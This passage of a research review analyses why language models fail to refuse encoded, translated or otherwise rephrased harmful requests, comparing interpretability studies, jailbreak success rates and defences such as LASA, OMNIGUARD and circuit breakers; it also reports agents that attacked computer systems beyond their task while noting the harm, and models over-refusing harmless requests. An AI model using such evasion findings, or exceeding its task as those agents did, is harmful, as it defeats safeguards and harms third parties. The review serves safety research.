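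A comparable test with encoded requests would insert a correct decoding into the model's reasoning in some runs and unrelated text of the same length in others. If refusals rose only for harmful requests with the correct decoding, the absence of the request in plain words would explain why the model had failed to refuse.

### When the reasoning recognises harm and the model still complies

Writing the request in plain words can't be enough to restore refusal, because Sarvam-30B already reasons mostly in English and still needed steering at every generated token to recover many of its refusals.

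In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason in other reasoning models. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply. There was little or no drop in models that reliably refused.

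The probe may have learned to detect harm rather than the intention to refuse that Yin and colleagues assume it measured. Its training examples were harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so either difference could have separated them. If the probe detected harm, its high values during the reasoning would mean that the model had detected the harm, and the drop would occur where the model's state changes from representing the request to preparing the reply. Zhao and colleagues found a similar change between the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt.

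Intervening on attention heads gives stronger evidence that something suppresses refusal at this point. Yin and colleagues identified heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning, and ablating a small set of them brought attack success below 10 percent. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop in refusal score smaller and refusals more frequent, so in these models a longer chain of thought could make the final reply less safe.

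The most capable models can also recognise harm and go ahead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined AI agents that attacked computer systems outside their assigned task. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned real-world harm in 40 percent of the runs where it attacked, and GPT-6 Astra's did so in 99 percent. The agents often treated the consequences as acceptable or assumed that they had permission. They chose these attacks during a task and were not answering rephrased requests, so the figures don't measure how often such models answer a request after decoding it.

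## Does the depth of convergence predict which rephrasings succeed?

If the late-meaning explanation is right, researchers should be able to use convergence layers alone to predict which rephrasings will work, without sending any harmful requests. Most attempts at prediction have used other internal measurements, such as the strength of the harm signal. Findings conflict on what a successful attack does to that signal, and they also depend on how researchers define success.

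### A refusal doesn't show that the model recognised harm

Tests of encoded requests usually include only harmful ones, so they can't show whether a model would refuse harmless ones too. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and with some letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. With the lookalike letters, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 percent of both the harmful and the harmless requests, so its harm gap, the difference between the two refusal rates, fell from 0.82 in plain text to zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 percent of the harmful requests and 30 percent of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.61.

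A test with only harmful requests would rate Llama slightly safer than Qwen. It would also make the four models look nearly the same when requests are written in lookalike letters, because their refusal rates for harmful requests then differed by at most 8 percentage points, compared with 57 in plain text. For harmless requests, the largest difference grew from 15 points in plain text to 69 with lookalike letters.

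The refusals in these figures include replies that the judge counted even though they only repeated the request or went off topic. Two other models checked a sample of the verdicts, and one classed 63 percent of the counted refusals as repetition or irrelevance, the other 49 percent. Llama's 99 percent is therefore closer to the share of requests it didn't help with than the share it declined. The four models could restore 88 to 98 percent of the harmful requests when asked to, so an inability to read the letters doesn't explain Llama's rate, though a model that can decode a text on request may not do so while answering it.

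The altered requests also came inside a template, a short text telling the model that the request was encoded. To separate the effect of the template from that of the letters, Zhang and colleagues put the same template around unaltered requests. A separate run with all three conditions gave these refusal rates:

| Harmful / harmless requests refused | Plain | Template only | Template and altered letters |
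|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

The total loss of harm gap is the sum of two steps:

(plain gap − template-only gap) + (template-only gap − encoded gap).

Llama loses 0.67 from the template and another 0.17 from changing the letters, so the template accounts for four fifths of the loss. Qwen loses 0.02 from the template and another 0.25 from the letters, so nearly all of its loss comes from the letters.

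Llama's result is hard to explain by depth of convergence. The template-only requests are in ordinary English, so their meaning should form about as early as usual, yet Llama refused 83 percent of the harmless ones, up from 10 percent. Comparing the convergence layer of altered letters with Llama's refusals would therefore make an effect that comes mostly from the announcement look like an effect of the letters.

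Results also differ between encodings. Zhang and colleagues tested a second one, which replaces ordinary letters with the bold letters used in mathematics. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could all decode it perfectly when asked. Llama refused 59 percent of harmful requests and 41 percent of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18, compared with zero for lookalike letters. Qwen's gap was 0.77, larger than with lookalike letters, and Tülu's was 0.38. Mistral couldn't read the text and refused everything, so its result doesn't show whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The complete loss of the gap was therefore specific to Llama with lookalike letters. Llama's result with bold letters also shows that a model can decode a text perfectly when asked and still lose most of its harm gap.

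### Safety training raised both gaps

Zhang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through the three stages of its published post-training. The model first imitates example replies, then learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and finally receives rewards for replies that a program can check.

| After this stage | Plain gap | Gap with lookalike letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
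| Preference pairs | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Checkable rewards | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Most of the improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The refusal rate for these requests fell from 45 to 16 percent in plain text and from 79 to 48 percent with lookalike letters. For harmful requests with lookalike letters, it fell only from 99 to 94 percent. A test without harmless requests would not have shown the improvement, and its results might even have suggested a small decline.

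Over the whole pipeline, training improved both conditions by about the same amount, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. Their claim that it never narrowed the distance between them is too strong, because the distance grew to 0.50 midway through and then shrank to 0.34. In their comparison of the four finished models, the 95 percent interval for Tülu's distance ran from 0.20 to 0.48, so they could easily have missed a moderate overall narrowing. The experiment does establish that a model can become much better at separating harmful from harmless encoded requests while its refusal rate for harmful ones hardly changes.

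### Do attacks hide the harm or leave it unused?

If rephrasings succeed by hiding harm from the model, those that weaken the harm signal most should succeed most often. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built a harm direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them that kept most of the words and sentence structure. Then they measured how closely the model's internal state at the end of each prompt's instruction matched that direction.

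Successful attacks weakened the harm signal in most of the models, strongly in Vicuna-13B and much less in MPT-7B. But the size of the drop didn't match the success rate. An attack built around writing poems caused one of the largest drops, yet it succeeded on only 33 percent of requests in Vicuna-13B. A persona attack succeeded on 97 percent of requests in Qwen1.5-14B, though it caused a smaller drop.

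Some of the drop may reflect lost refusal rather than hidden harm. Ball and colleagues measured it at the marker that ends the instruction, close to where refusal forms. When they built the harm direction by averaging over all the instruction's tokens, the drops shrank in every model except MPT-7B.

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case that attacks hide a request's harmfulness. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether jailbreaks take effect in low, middle or deep layers, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to samples of around 100 prompts. They collected 32,507 prompts, including seven kinds of attack, and mapped the last token's state in each layer of Vicuna-7B. Ordinary harmful requests formed a cluster, and successful attacks fell mostly outside it. Their shift away from the cluster began in the lowest layers and was largest in the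 low and middle ones.

A larger sample makes the map more reliable, but it doesn't show what the distances mean. The map reflects the whole state, including style, length and format, and jailbreak text changes all of these. A shift already present in the lowest layers probably reflects wording, because the model has hardly begun to combine the words into a request. A state could therefore move a long way without any change in its harm component.

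Gao and colleagues also moved the states of plain harmful requests by a distance r in random directions:

new state = old state + r × (a random direction of length 1).

As the model's internal state was shifted by a larger distance r, refusals fell from above 99 percent, with a sharp drop at a certain distance. The paper interprets this distance as the edge of a region in which the model detects harm. Because the distance increased with depth, the paper infers that states in lower layers are easier to push across the edge. But states also tend to get longer with depth, and a shift of 15 is half the length of a state of length 30 but only a twentieth of the length of a state of length 300. Measuring r relative to the typical length of states in each layer would show whether the lower layers are really more fragile.

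Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, reach almost the opposite conclusion, that attacks leave the harm signal in place and bypass it. They studied Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, using only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attack. About 10,000 attempts yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. The researchers traced the refusal direction backwards from layer 12 or 14 to find what each attention head below it contributed. They scored a head by

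score = (the head's output at the end of the instruction) · (the refusal direction, translated into that head's own coordinates).

They selected heads whose scores differed clearly between harmful and harmless requests, and also between plain and attacked ones. In Llama-3, the attacks lowered the scores of 21 of these heads (the suppressed heads) and raised the scores of 17. In Llama-2, the numbers were 20 and 19. More than 60 percent of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while most of the heads with raised scores were in layers 5 to 12. Pushing eight of the suppressed heads against refusal made Llama-3 answer 95 percent of plain harmful requests and Llama-2 about 82 percent. The same push on about 20 random heads made the models answer only 4 and 10 percent.

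These interventions show that losing a few early heads is enough to stop refusal. The claim that the model still recognises harm has weaker support. By the researchers' measure, average activity in the middle layers was 28 percent lower under attack than for plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 44 percent lower in Llama-2. The extra activity in the higher-scoring heads also came from the attack text, while the words of the harmful request contributed about equally to both groups of heads. The higher-scoring heads may therefore respond to text that looks like a jailbreak. Testing harmless requests inside the same attack text would provide the missing comparison.

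Yin and colleagues report some further evidence that a useful signal remains. A detector that reads a broader set of the models' internal activations often identified harmful prompts much better than the models' own refusals did. On WildJailbreak, it scored 0.907 out of 1 for Qwen-7B, compared with 0.483 for the model's refusals. For Llama-3-8B, which already refused well, the improvement was smaller, from 0.888 to 0.943.

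Zhang and colleagues tried to answer this question for encoded text but withdrew their result. They trained a probe on plain requests, and it sorted encoded versions of the same requests almost perfectly. On encoded versions of new requests, its chance of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one fell to between 62 and 81 percent, below its performance on plain text. This suggests that encoding weakens the harm signal, but they used 100 requests of each kind and did not intervene on the model, so they leave the question open.

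Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Gao and colleagues measured the position of the whole state, Ball and colleagues measured a harm direction near the point where refusal forms, and Yin and colleagues measured a refusal direction. None of these readings separates harm from refusal as well as a reading at the last token of the request. Chua and colleagues also found that some kinds of attack lower the harm signal while others leave it intact, so an average over several kinds can support either conclusion, depending on the mix.

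### Probes that predict success

Researchers can also train a probe to predict success directly, without a theory of what the attack does. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and reported 10,800 attempts, a total that would fit 35 methods plus the unaltered prompts. They trained probes for five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed. Successes and failures were equally common in the data, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three models and at least 70 percent for the other two.

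These probes were much less reliable on new kinds of attack. When Kirch and colleagues left one of the ten most successful methods out of the training data, the probes often did worse than guessing on that method. Mean accuracy was typically below 70 percent. The probes transferred better only on a model from the Mistral family that its developer hadn't trained for safety.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different internal features. A simpler explanation is that the original probes may have learned only to identify the attack method, since their training and test data contained the same methods. If one method succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, a probe that only identifies the method can predict the outcome with 90 percent accuracy without detecting anything about harm or refusal. It would have no basis for predicting the success of an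 unfamiliar method. A test within a single method, comparing the requests it works on with those it fails on, would remove this shortcut.

However, the probes do pick up something that affects behaviour. When the researchers changed the models' states in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with success, the success rate nearly doubled. Changes in the opposite direction reduced it about as much as additional safety training did. These results don't show whether the features represent harm, refusal or the style of an attack.

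Ball and colleagues found signs that different kinds of attack share a mechanism. For each kind, they averaged the difference between the model's states with and without the attack, which gave a "jailbreak vector". Subtracting one attack's vector while the model processed other kinds of attack stopped most of them. All the test attacks had originally succeeded. After the subtraction, at most 14 percent still worked on average, and with most vectors fewer than 5 percent did. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57 to 71 percent working.

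The two findings are compatible. A jailbreak vector points from a state that leads to refusal towards one that leads to an answer, so subtracting it may restore refusal however the attack removed it. Probing is harder because the probe must detect the particular state that a new attack produces. Attacks could begin in different ways and still end in the same loss of refusal. If so, a measurement late in the network would predict success better than one near the layer where meaning forms, but it would reveal less about the cause.

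### How much depends on the training run?

A prediction that works for one model may fail for another trained in exactly the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures how much a model's pattern of failures depends on its particular pretraining run. It uses 1-billion-parameter models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. The researchers safety-trained two copies of each model, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each one answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

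For every pair of models, they correlated the share of replies to each prompt that were not refusals. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of that share, so they corrected the correlation for sampling noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where r is the raw correlation and each ρ is how well a model's results agree with themselves when measured again. A raw correlation of 0.77 with both reliabilities at 0.95, for example, becomes 0.81.

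| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Changing the run matters more than changing the data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data. Repeating a run with its original random seed raised the correlation only to 0.844, because small differences in how the hardware does the calculations also change the result.

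Despite this, convergence depth could still predict much of the variation between prompts. Suppose each model's pattern is the sum of a part common to all runs on the same data and a part of its own, and the patterns vary by the same amount in every model. The correlation between two runs then equals the common part's share of the variance. If convergence depth were the same in every run, it could explain up to 81 percent of the variation between prompts. If depth differs between runs, depth measured separately in each model might explain more.

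Broad predictions should therefore carry over fairly well between runs. The prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same data 93 percent as often. Detailed predictions carry over much less, because the correlation between runs fell to about 0.42 once the average effect of each template and each request was removed. Which template works with which request thus depends largely on the run. These results all come from small models and prompts that wrap a request in jailbreak text, so it is still unknown whether translations and ciphers vary as much between runs.

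The study's appendices examine whether differences in refusal readings explain differences between runs. Within each of twelve models, prompts with a higher reading along the refusal direction were less likely to get past the model, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.78. When a prompt had different readings in two runs, it also tended to be refused more often in the run with the higher reading. The strength of this link was 0.575 at the last token in layer 13 of 16 (counting from 0), but only 0.306 at the token before it in layer 11.

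The researchers then edited one model so that its refusal reading for each prompt matched the reading in another run. They measured how far the edit moved the model's pattern of failures towards the other run's:

closure = [r(edited, other run) − r(original, other run)] / [r(original, its own copy) − r(original, other run)].

The "copy" is a model from the same pretraining run with a different order of safety training. If the original model correlates at 0.82 with the other run and 0.98 with its copy, the gap is 0.16. An edit that raises the correlation with the other run to 0.90 closes 0.08 of that gap, for a closure of 0.5. Closure averaged 0.492 over 12 pairs. Giving the readings to the wrong prompts moved the pattern away from the other run's, with a closure of −1.229. Editing at the layer 11 position had almost no effect on average.

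One number per prompt therefore accounts for about half of the difference between two runs. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reading and observed the outcome. But the number comes from the refusal direction about four fifths of the way through the network. It indicates how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, but not whether a low value arises because the model missed the harm, worked out the meaning too late, or linked harm to refusal too weakly. Harm readings hardly tracked the differences in refusal, but they mostly reflected the last token of the instruction, so they can't settle the question.

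### Predictions for each kind of rephrasing

None of these studies predicted in advance, from convergence depth alone, which rephrasings a model would answer. The table compares what depth would predict with what researchers observed. "Not measured" means that no depth measurement is available.

| Kind of rephrasing | When meaning forms relative to refusal | What that predicts | What researchers observed | How direct is the test? |
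|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, widely spoken languages | Probably in time: clustering peaks at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal about as often as in English | Mostly so, but Llama failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests in Japanese and 29% in Korean | Indirect: separate studies, and one depth for all languages |
| Translation, low-resource languages | Not measured; refusal directions most resemble the English one late for Bashkir and earlier for Tajik | More refusals in Tajik, if those layers reflect meaning | Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik | Indirect: refusal directions stand in for meaning |
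| Cipher | Not measured in ordinary models | On-topic answers, if meaning forms late | Three small models mostly tried to decode the text | Partial: an intervention on refusal, but no proof of understanding |
| Lookalike letters | Not measured | No prediction | Harm gap fell to 0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 in Qwen2.5-7B | None: behaviour only |
| Non-standard spelling or script | Not measured; the meaning may not form without a prompt to decode | Confused replies, and more refusals after decoding | Many off-topic replies; decoding first raised refusal in 11 of 15 combinations | Partial: changes the text, but doesn't measure layers |
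| Past tense | Not measured; presumably early | Refusal about as often as in the present tense | GPT-4o answered 57% instead of 1% | None: behaviour only |
| Disguised wording | In time for requests that models refused; not measured for those they answered | Refusal of the requests whose harm forms in time | Llama-3.1-8B answered about 70%; harm features kept 90% of their activity where the disguise changed refusal to an answer | Partial: the timing test covers only refused requests |
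| Verse | Not measured | Refusal about as often as in prose, unless metaphors delay the meaning | Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 47% instead of 10% | Indirect: attention patterns only |

Translation into widely spoken languages is the only rephrasing with both convergence depth and refusal rates measured in the same model. The prediction that refusal rates should change little is roughly right there, but predicting little change is easy. A simple next step would be to measure each language separately in Llama-3.1-8B, to see whether Japanese and Korean converge later than French.

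Depth is unlikely to explain success when the request stays in plain English. Most of the attacks that Ball and colleagues analysed add instructions or a story around the original words, yet success rates in their main analysis ranged from 26 to 97 percent on Vicuna-13B. A persona or a list of rules could weaken refusal even if the model encodes the request's meaning as early as usual. The same probably applies to past-tense requests and most disguised wording.

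A fair test would therefore focus on translations, scripts and encodings that the model has been shown to read. Researchers could measure the convergence layer of each form with harmless requests, publish a predicted ranking, and only then measure the harm gap. Any template would need to be tested separately with unaltered text. The test would also need enough forms, because with ten, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

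Even if the depth of convergence predicted which rephrasings succeed, that would not show that depth affects refusal. Forms that are rare in pretraining probably converge at later layers, and they are probably rare in safety training too. Late convergence could therefore correlate with failed refusals without causing them. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to change the convergence layer in a single model while keeping its safety training the same, and see whether refusal changes.

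## Does training refusal on the shared representation close the gap?

Although the layer at which wordings converge is hard to change, researchers can change which layer's representation of a request they use in safety training. If refusal fails because it depends on a request's form, a model that refuses based on the shared representation should also refuse in languages its safety training never covered. *LASA* tests this idea most directly, by training models on English, Chinese and Korean and then testing them in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese.

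### How LASA works

The method has three stages:

1. The researchers find the semantic bottleneck, the layer where requests cluster best by meaning.
2. They freeze the model and train a small classifier on the states in that layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the three training languages. If p is the classifier's estimated probability of harm, training minimises −log p for harmful requests and −log(1 − p) for harmless ones. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier adds about 0.26 percent to the parameters.
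3. They train the model itself to reply on the basis of both the request and the classifier's verdict. For each example reply, training adjusts

log [P_new(reply | request, verdict) / P_old(reply | request, verdict)],

raising it for desirable replies, such as refusals of harmful requests, and lowering it for undesirable ones. This last step uses an existing training method called KTO. Two other methods worked about as well in its place.

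LASA connects the bottleneck layer to refusal through added text, not inside the network. When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts a plain-text sentence before the reply, labelling the request as harmful and instructing the model to refuse in the user's language. The model processes this sentence from the first layer upwards, like any other text. When the classifier detects no harm, the model replies as usual.

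### Results in languages left out of training

Averaged over ten languages and two sets of requests, the attack success rate fell from 24.7 to 2.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 18.8 to 4.1 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the improvement in Llama didn't depend on the shared layer. KTO without the classifier produced more than nine tenths of the drop, lowering the average to 4.4 percent. Ordinary training in the same three languages also carried over well to Thai, Italian, Arabic and Vietnamese.

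LASA's main advantage was in Swahili. The comparison covered six other training methods, one that imitates good replies and five that learn from labelled or ranked ones:

| Attack success rate | Before training | Best of six other methods | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili, MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama, Swahili, translated HarmBench | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama, Bengali, MultiJail | 39% | 9% | 5% |
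| Llama, Bengali, translated HarmBench | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen, Swahili, MultiJail | 56% | 44% | 13% |
| Qwen, Swahili, translated HarmBench | 86% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen, Bengali, MultiJail | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen, Bengali, translated HarmBench | 52% | 14% | 16% |

On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, the other methods left Qwen's rate in Swahili at 44 to 57 percent, hardly better than before training. That is good evidence that a harm signal from the bottleneck can carry over to a language where ordinary safety training doesn't.

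In Bengali, the best simpler method did slightly better than LASA on translated HarmBench in both models. These differences may amount to two replies, because nearly all the results are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 requests per language. The gap was larger for Javanese in Qwen, where a simpler method called ORPO scored 1 percent and LASA scored 6 percent (lower is better). ORPO also did better on requests that used emoji to hint at their meaning, scoring 4 percent to LASA's 11.

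The Swahili results are somewhat less certain than the rest because GPT-4o, which judged the replies, agreed with human raters less often in Swahili. In a check of 200 replies, apparently 20 per language, it agreed with them on 80 percent in Swahili and at least 95 percent in every other language. Such errors are unlikely to explain a 31-point difference unless they happened to favour LASA.

The comparison also puts some of the other methods at a disadvantage. *MPO* (2025), for example, measures how strongly a model prefers safe replies to unsafe ones in its dominant language, then trains the model to match that preference in other languages. In the LASA experiment, it could do this only for Chinese and Korean. The comparison is therefore a fair test of how the methods perform on unseen languages, but it doesn't show how well MPO would do with Swahili data.

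### The model has to understand the request

The classifier can only use what the model already represents. In the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier's accuracy on Swahili requests rose with the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in Swahili. The relationship fitted the curve

classifier accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × MMLU score)),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The fit was very close, with an R² of 0.988. But *LASA* lists only six Qwen2.5 models, and a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit six points. The general trend is more convincing than the exact shape, since it also appeared for Thai and in the Qwen3 family.

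LASA should therefore help least with languages the model handles poorly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, finds that other kinds of safety training also mainly help languages well represented in pretraining. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal structure that represents safety in English, though its evidence is correlational.

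### Detectors that read a shared layer

A classifier on a shared layer can also work as a separate detector that blocks harmful requests. It can detect a request's meaning after the model has decided whether to refuse, because the system can still withhold the reply. Meaning that emerges late is therefore much less of a problem for a detector than for refusal inside the model.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built such a detector for Llama-3.3-70B. They chose its layer by computing

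U = (mean cosine between translations) − (mean cosine between unrelated sentences).

The subtraction removes much of the similarity that all states share. U peaked at layer 57 of 81 for natural languages. It was much lower for ciphers, which suggests that the model often failed to represent their meaning. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,800 requests translated into about half of 73 languages and ciphers, then tested it on the rest.

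OMNIGUARD was 81.9 percent accurate on the unseen languages and ciphers, compared with 75.1 percent for PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier fine-tuned on the same training languages. But five of the seven test sets seem to contain only harmful requests. Another detector, which flagged almost nothing, scored close to 0 percent on those five and about 50 percent on the other two. A detector that flagged everything would therefore average about 86 percent, more than OMNIGUARD.

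The two mixed sets are more informative. OMNIGUARD scored 72.8 and 71.4 percent on them, so it separates harmful from harmless text, but PolyGuard scored slightly higher, at 74.1 and 72.3 percent. OMNIGUARD's advantage on the harmful sets may come partly from flagging more text of every kind.

The cipher results have the same weakness. OMNIGUARD was 73.1 percent accurate on ciphers and PolyGuard 21.3 percent, but the stricter version of AegisGuard, an older detector, reached 83.2 percent and may just be flagging unfamiliar text. Some of the "unseen" ciphers were also close variants of ciphers in OMNIGUARD's training data.

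Another test used requests disguised as computer code. A version of OMNIGUARD trained only on English was right about half the time, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples in this form, its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the detector may have learned to tell the datasets apart.

### Training on internal states

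Circuit breakers are a training method that works on the states behind a harmful answer, whatever request led to it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, ran harmful text through the original model and a copy in training. They penalised

max(0, cos(new state, original state)),

which pushes the copy's states for harmful text away from the original direction until the two are perpendicular. For harmless text, they penalised the distance between the two states instead, so that ordinary behaviour would change little. The penalty for harmful text applied at layers 10 and 20 of 32-layer models. A model trained this way tends to break into meaningless text when it starts to write a harmful answer.

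If harmful answers depend on the same internal states however the request is worded, training with circuit breakers should cover new wordings. It cut the average success rate of harmful requests translated into six languages from 19.3 to 3.5 percent in Llama-3-8B, and from 34.1 to 7.3 percent in Mistral-7B. But a version of Mistral-7B trained against one kind of optimised attack text reached 4.7 percent, so good results on translations don't require training on internal states. That version was much weaker against the full range of attacks, which succeeded 31.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 9.8 percent for circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues don't list ciphers or encodings as a category of attack.

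The results for low-resource languages are hard to interpret. Before the training, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 50.7 percent of requests in Chinese but only 6.6 percent in Zulu. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) gives a likely reason for such low figures: small models often can't write coherent text in these languages, so attacks fail even when the model doesn't refuse.

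The choice of judge can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) scored attacks in low-resource languages on Llama 2 in three ways. The success rate was 92 percent by keyword matching, 50 percent by a fine-tuned classifier and 2 percent by a language model using a published set of criteria. So the 3.5 percent for circuit breakers and the 2.8 percent for LASA don't show which method works better.

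Later work points to further weaknesses. According to *Training with Honeypots* (2026), a model may satisfy the training objective by shifting its internal states without making harmful answers much less likely. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that circuit breakers don't work well against requests that build up over a conversation. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) reports that two common encodings got past most of the defences it tested on Mistral and Llama 2 models.

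Latent adversarial training instead searches for small changes to the model's internal states that would make it misbehave, and trains the model to behave well despite them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes* as protection against failures that developers haven't anticipated. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) developed a targeted version, which searches for changes that produce a particular harmful behaviour.

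Whether this protects against a new wording should depend on the layer where it is applied. Suppose training covers changes of up to length 5 around the state of an English request. If the Welsh version lies at distance 12 in layer 4 and distance 3 in layer 14, only training at layer 14 would cover it. Applying the method at several layers and comparing refusal in languages not used in training would test this.

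### Adding each new form to the training data

The alternative is to include every language in safety training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt, which reduced unsafe replies from ChatGPT but revealed a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) reduced the cost of producing such data. A language model removes the words that make an English request harmful, translates what remains, and fills the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. The harmful and harmless versions have nearly the same wording, so a model can't learn to refuse based on language or sentence pattern alone. They report that training on their dataset, which covers 44 languages, made models more resistant to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

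In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety components, the parts of the attention steps that matter for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones, and found that English shares some of them with other languages. Disabling the shared components in Qwen3-8B raised attack success in languages other than English from 18.1 to 27.6 percent, while disabling the same number of random components raised it only to 18.4 percent. They then trained only the English safety components, using translated requests.

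The result shows that refusal in English and other languages relies on some of the same components. But most attacks still failed after the researchers disabled those components, so their conclusion that other languages rely "strictly" on them is too strong. The training also included the target languages, so it doesn't test whether refusal carries over to languages left out of training.

Adding data is practical for languages because developers can list the ones their users speak. Encodings and styles are harder to cover because people can keep inventing new ones. Training on a shared representation would be most valuable for encodings and styles, but current evidence for it is also weakest in those cases.

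### The cost in harmless requests

*LASA* reports that the trained models kept their scores on general tests, but it doesn't report how often they refused harmless requests. That rate matters because every false alarm from the classifier produces an explicit instruction to refuse. If the classifier flags unusual text as harmful, the trained models could look safer while becoming less useful in the languages LASA is meant to help.

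Such omissions are common. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) notes that existing training-based defences aim to reduce harmful output but don't directly address excessive refusal. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on altered requests and two benchmarks that measure excessive refusal. They conclude that neither kind of test covers harmless requests in altered form.

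Neuwinger and colleagues' results for recent open models show how large the cost can be. They translated HarmBench and matched harmless requests into up to 60 languages, and also placed some requests inside jailbreak text:

| Model | Harmful, English: answered | Harmful, translated: answered | Harmless: refused | Harmless, in jailbreak text: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
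| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 26.6% |

On these requests, Qwen3.5 no longer has a gap between English and translations, and it refuses few harmless translations, so the older models in *LASA* are a poor guide to the size of the problem in the best open models now. However, Qwen3.5 refused almost a third of the harmless requests in jailbreak text, probably in part because it reacts to the form. Human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels, so all the refusal rates for harmless requests may be too high.

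Training on internal states can also damage the text itself. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that defences placed in early layers brought attack success to zero while making the model produce garbled output, such as endless repetition. It therefore recommends measuring

benign garble rate = garbled replies / all prompts

on a set of safe prompts. A comparison of layers that counts only successful attacks could favour a model that can no longer write.

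### Was refusal attached to the wrong layer?

*LASA* attributes the safety gap to a mismatch between meaning, which the model shares across languages, and safety training, which depends on language. Its strongest evidence comes from comparing classifiers placed at five layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The method worked best at the bottleneck and got worse towards either end of the network. With the classifier on the last layer, attack success averaged 8.0 percent, higher than the 4.4 percent for KTO alone.

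This shows where a classifier generalises best to new languages, but not which layer the model's refusal depends on. Verma and colleagues found much the same pattern without changing refusal. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, their detector was 64 percent accurate at layer 10, 73 percent at layer 57, 68 percent at layer 75 and 59 percent at the last layer. LASA's last-layer classifier may have done poorly because a model trained with warnings before harmful requests learns to answer when the warning is missing.

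Because of the inserted sentence, the improvement also fits several explanations. If meaning forms too late for refusal, the sentence gives the early layers an explicit verdict. If the link between harm and refusal is weak, an explicit instruction bypasses that link. The method would also help if the harm signal were faint, since a classifier can learn to respond to a weaker signal than the model needs to refuse.

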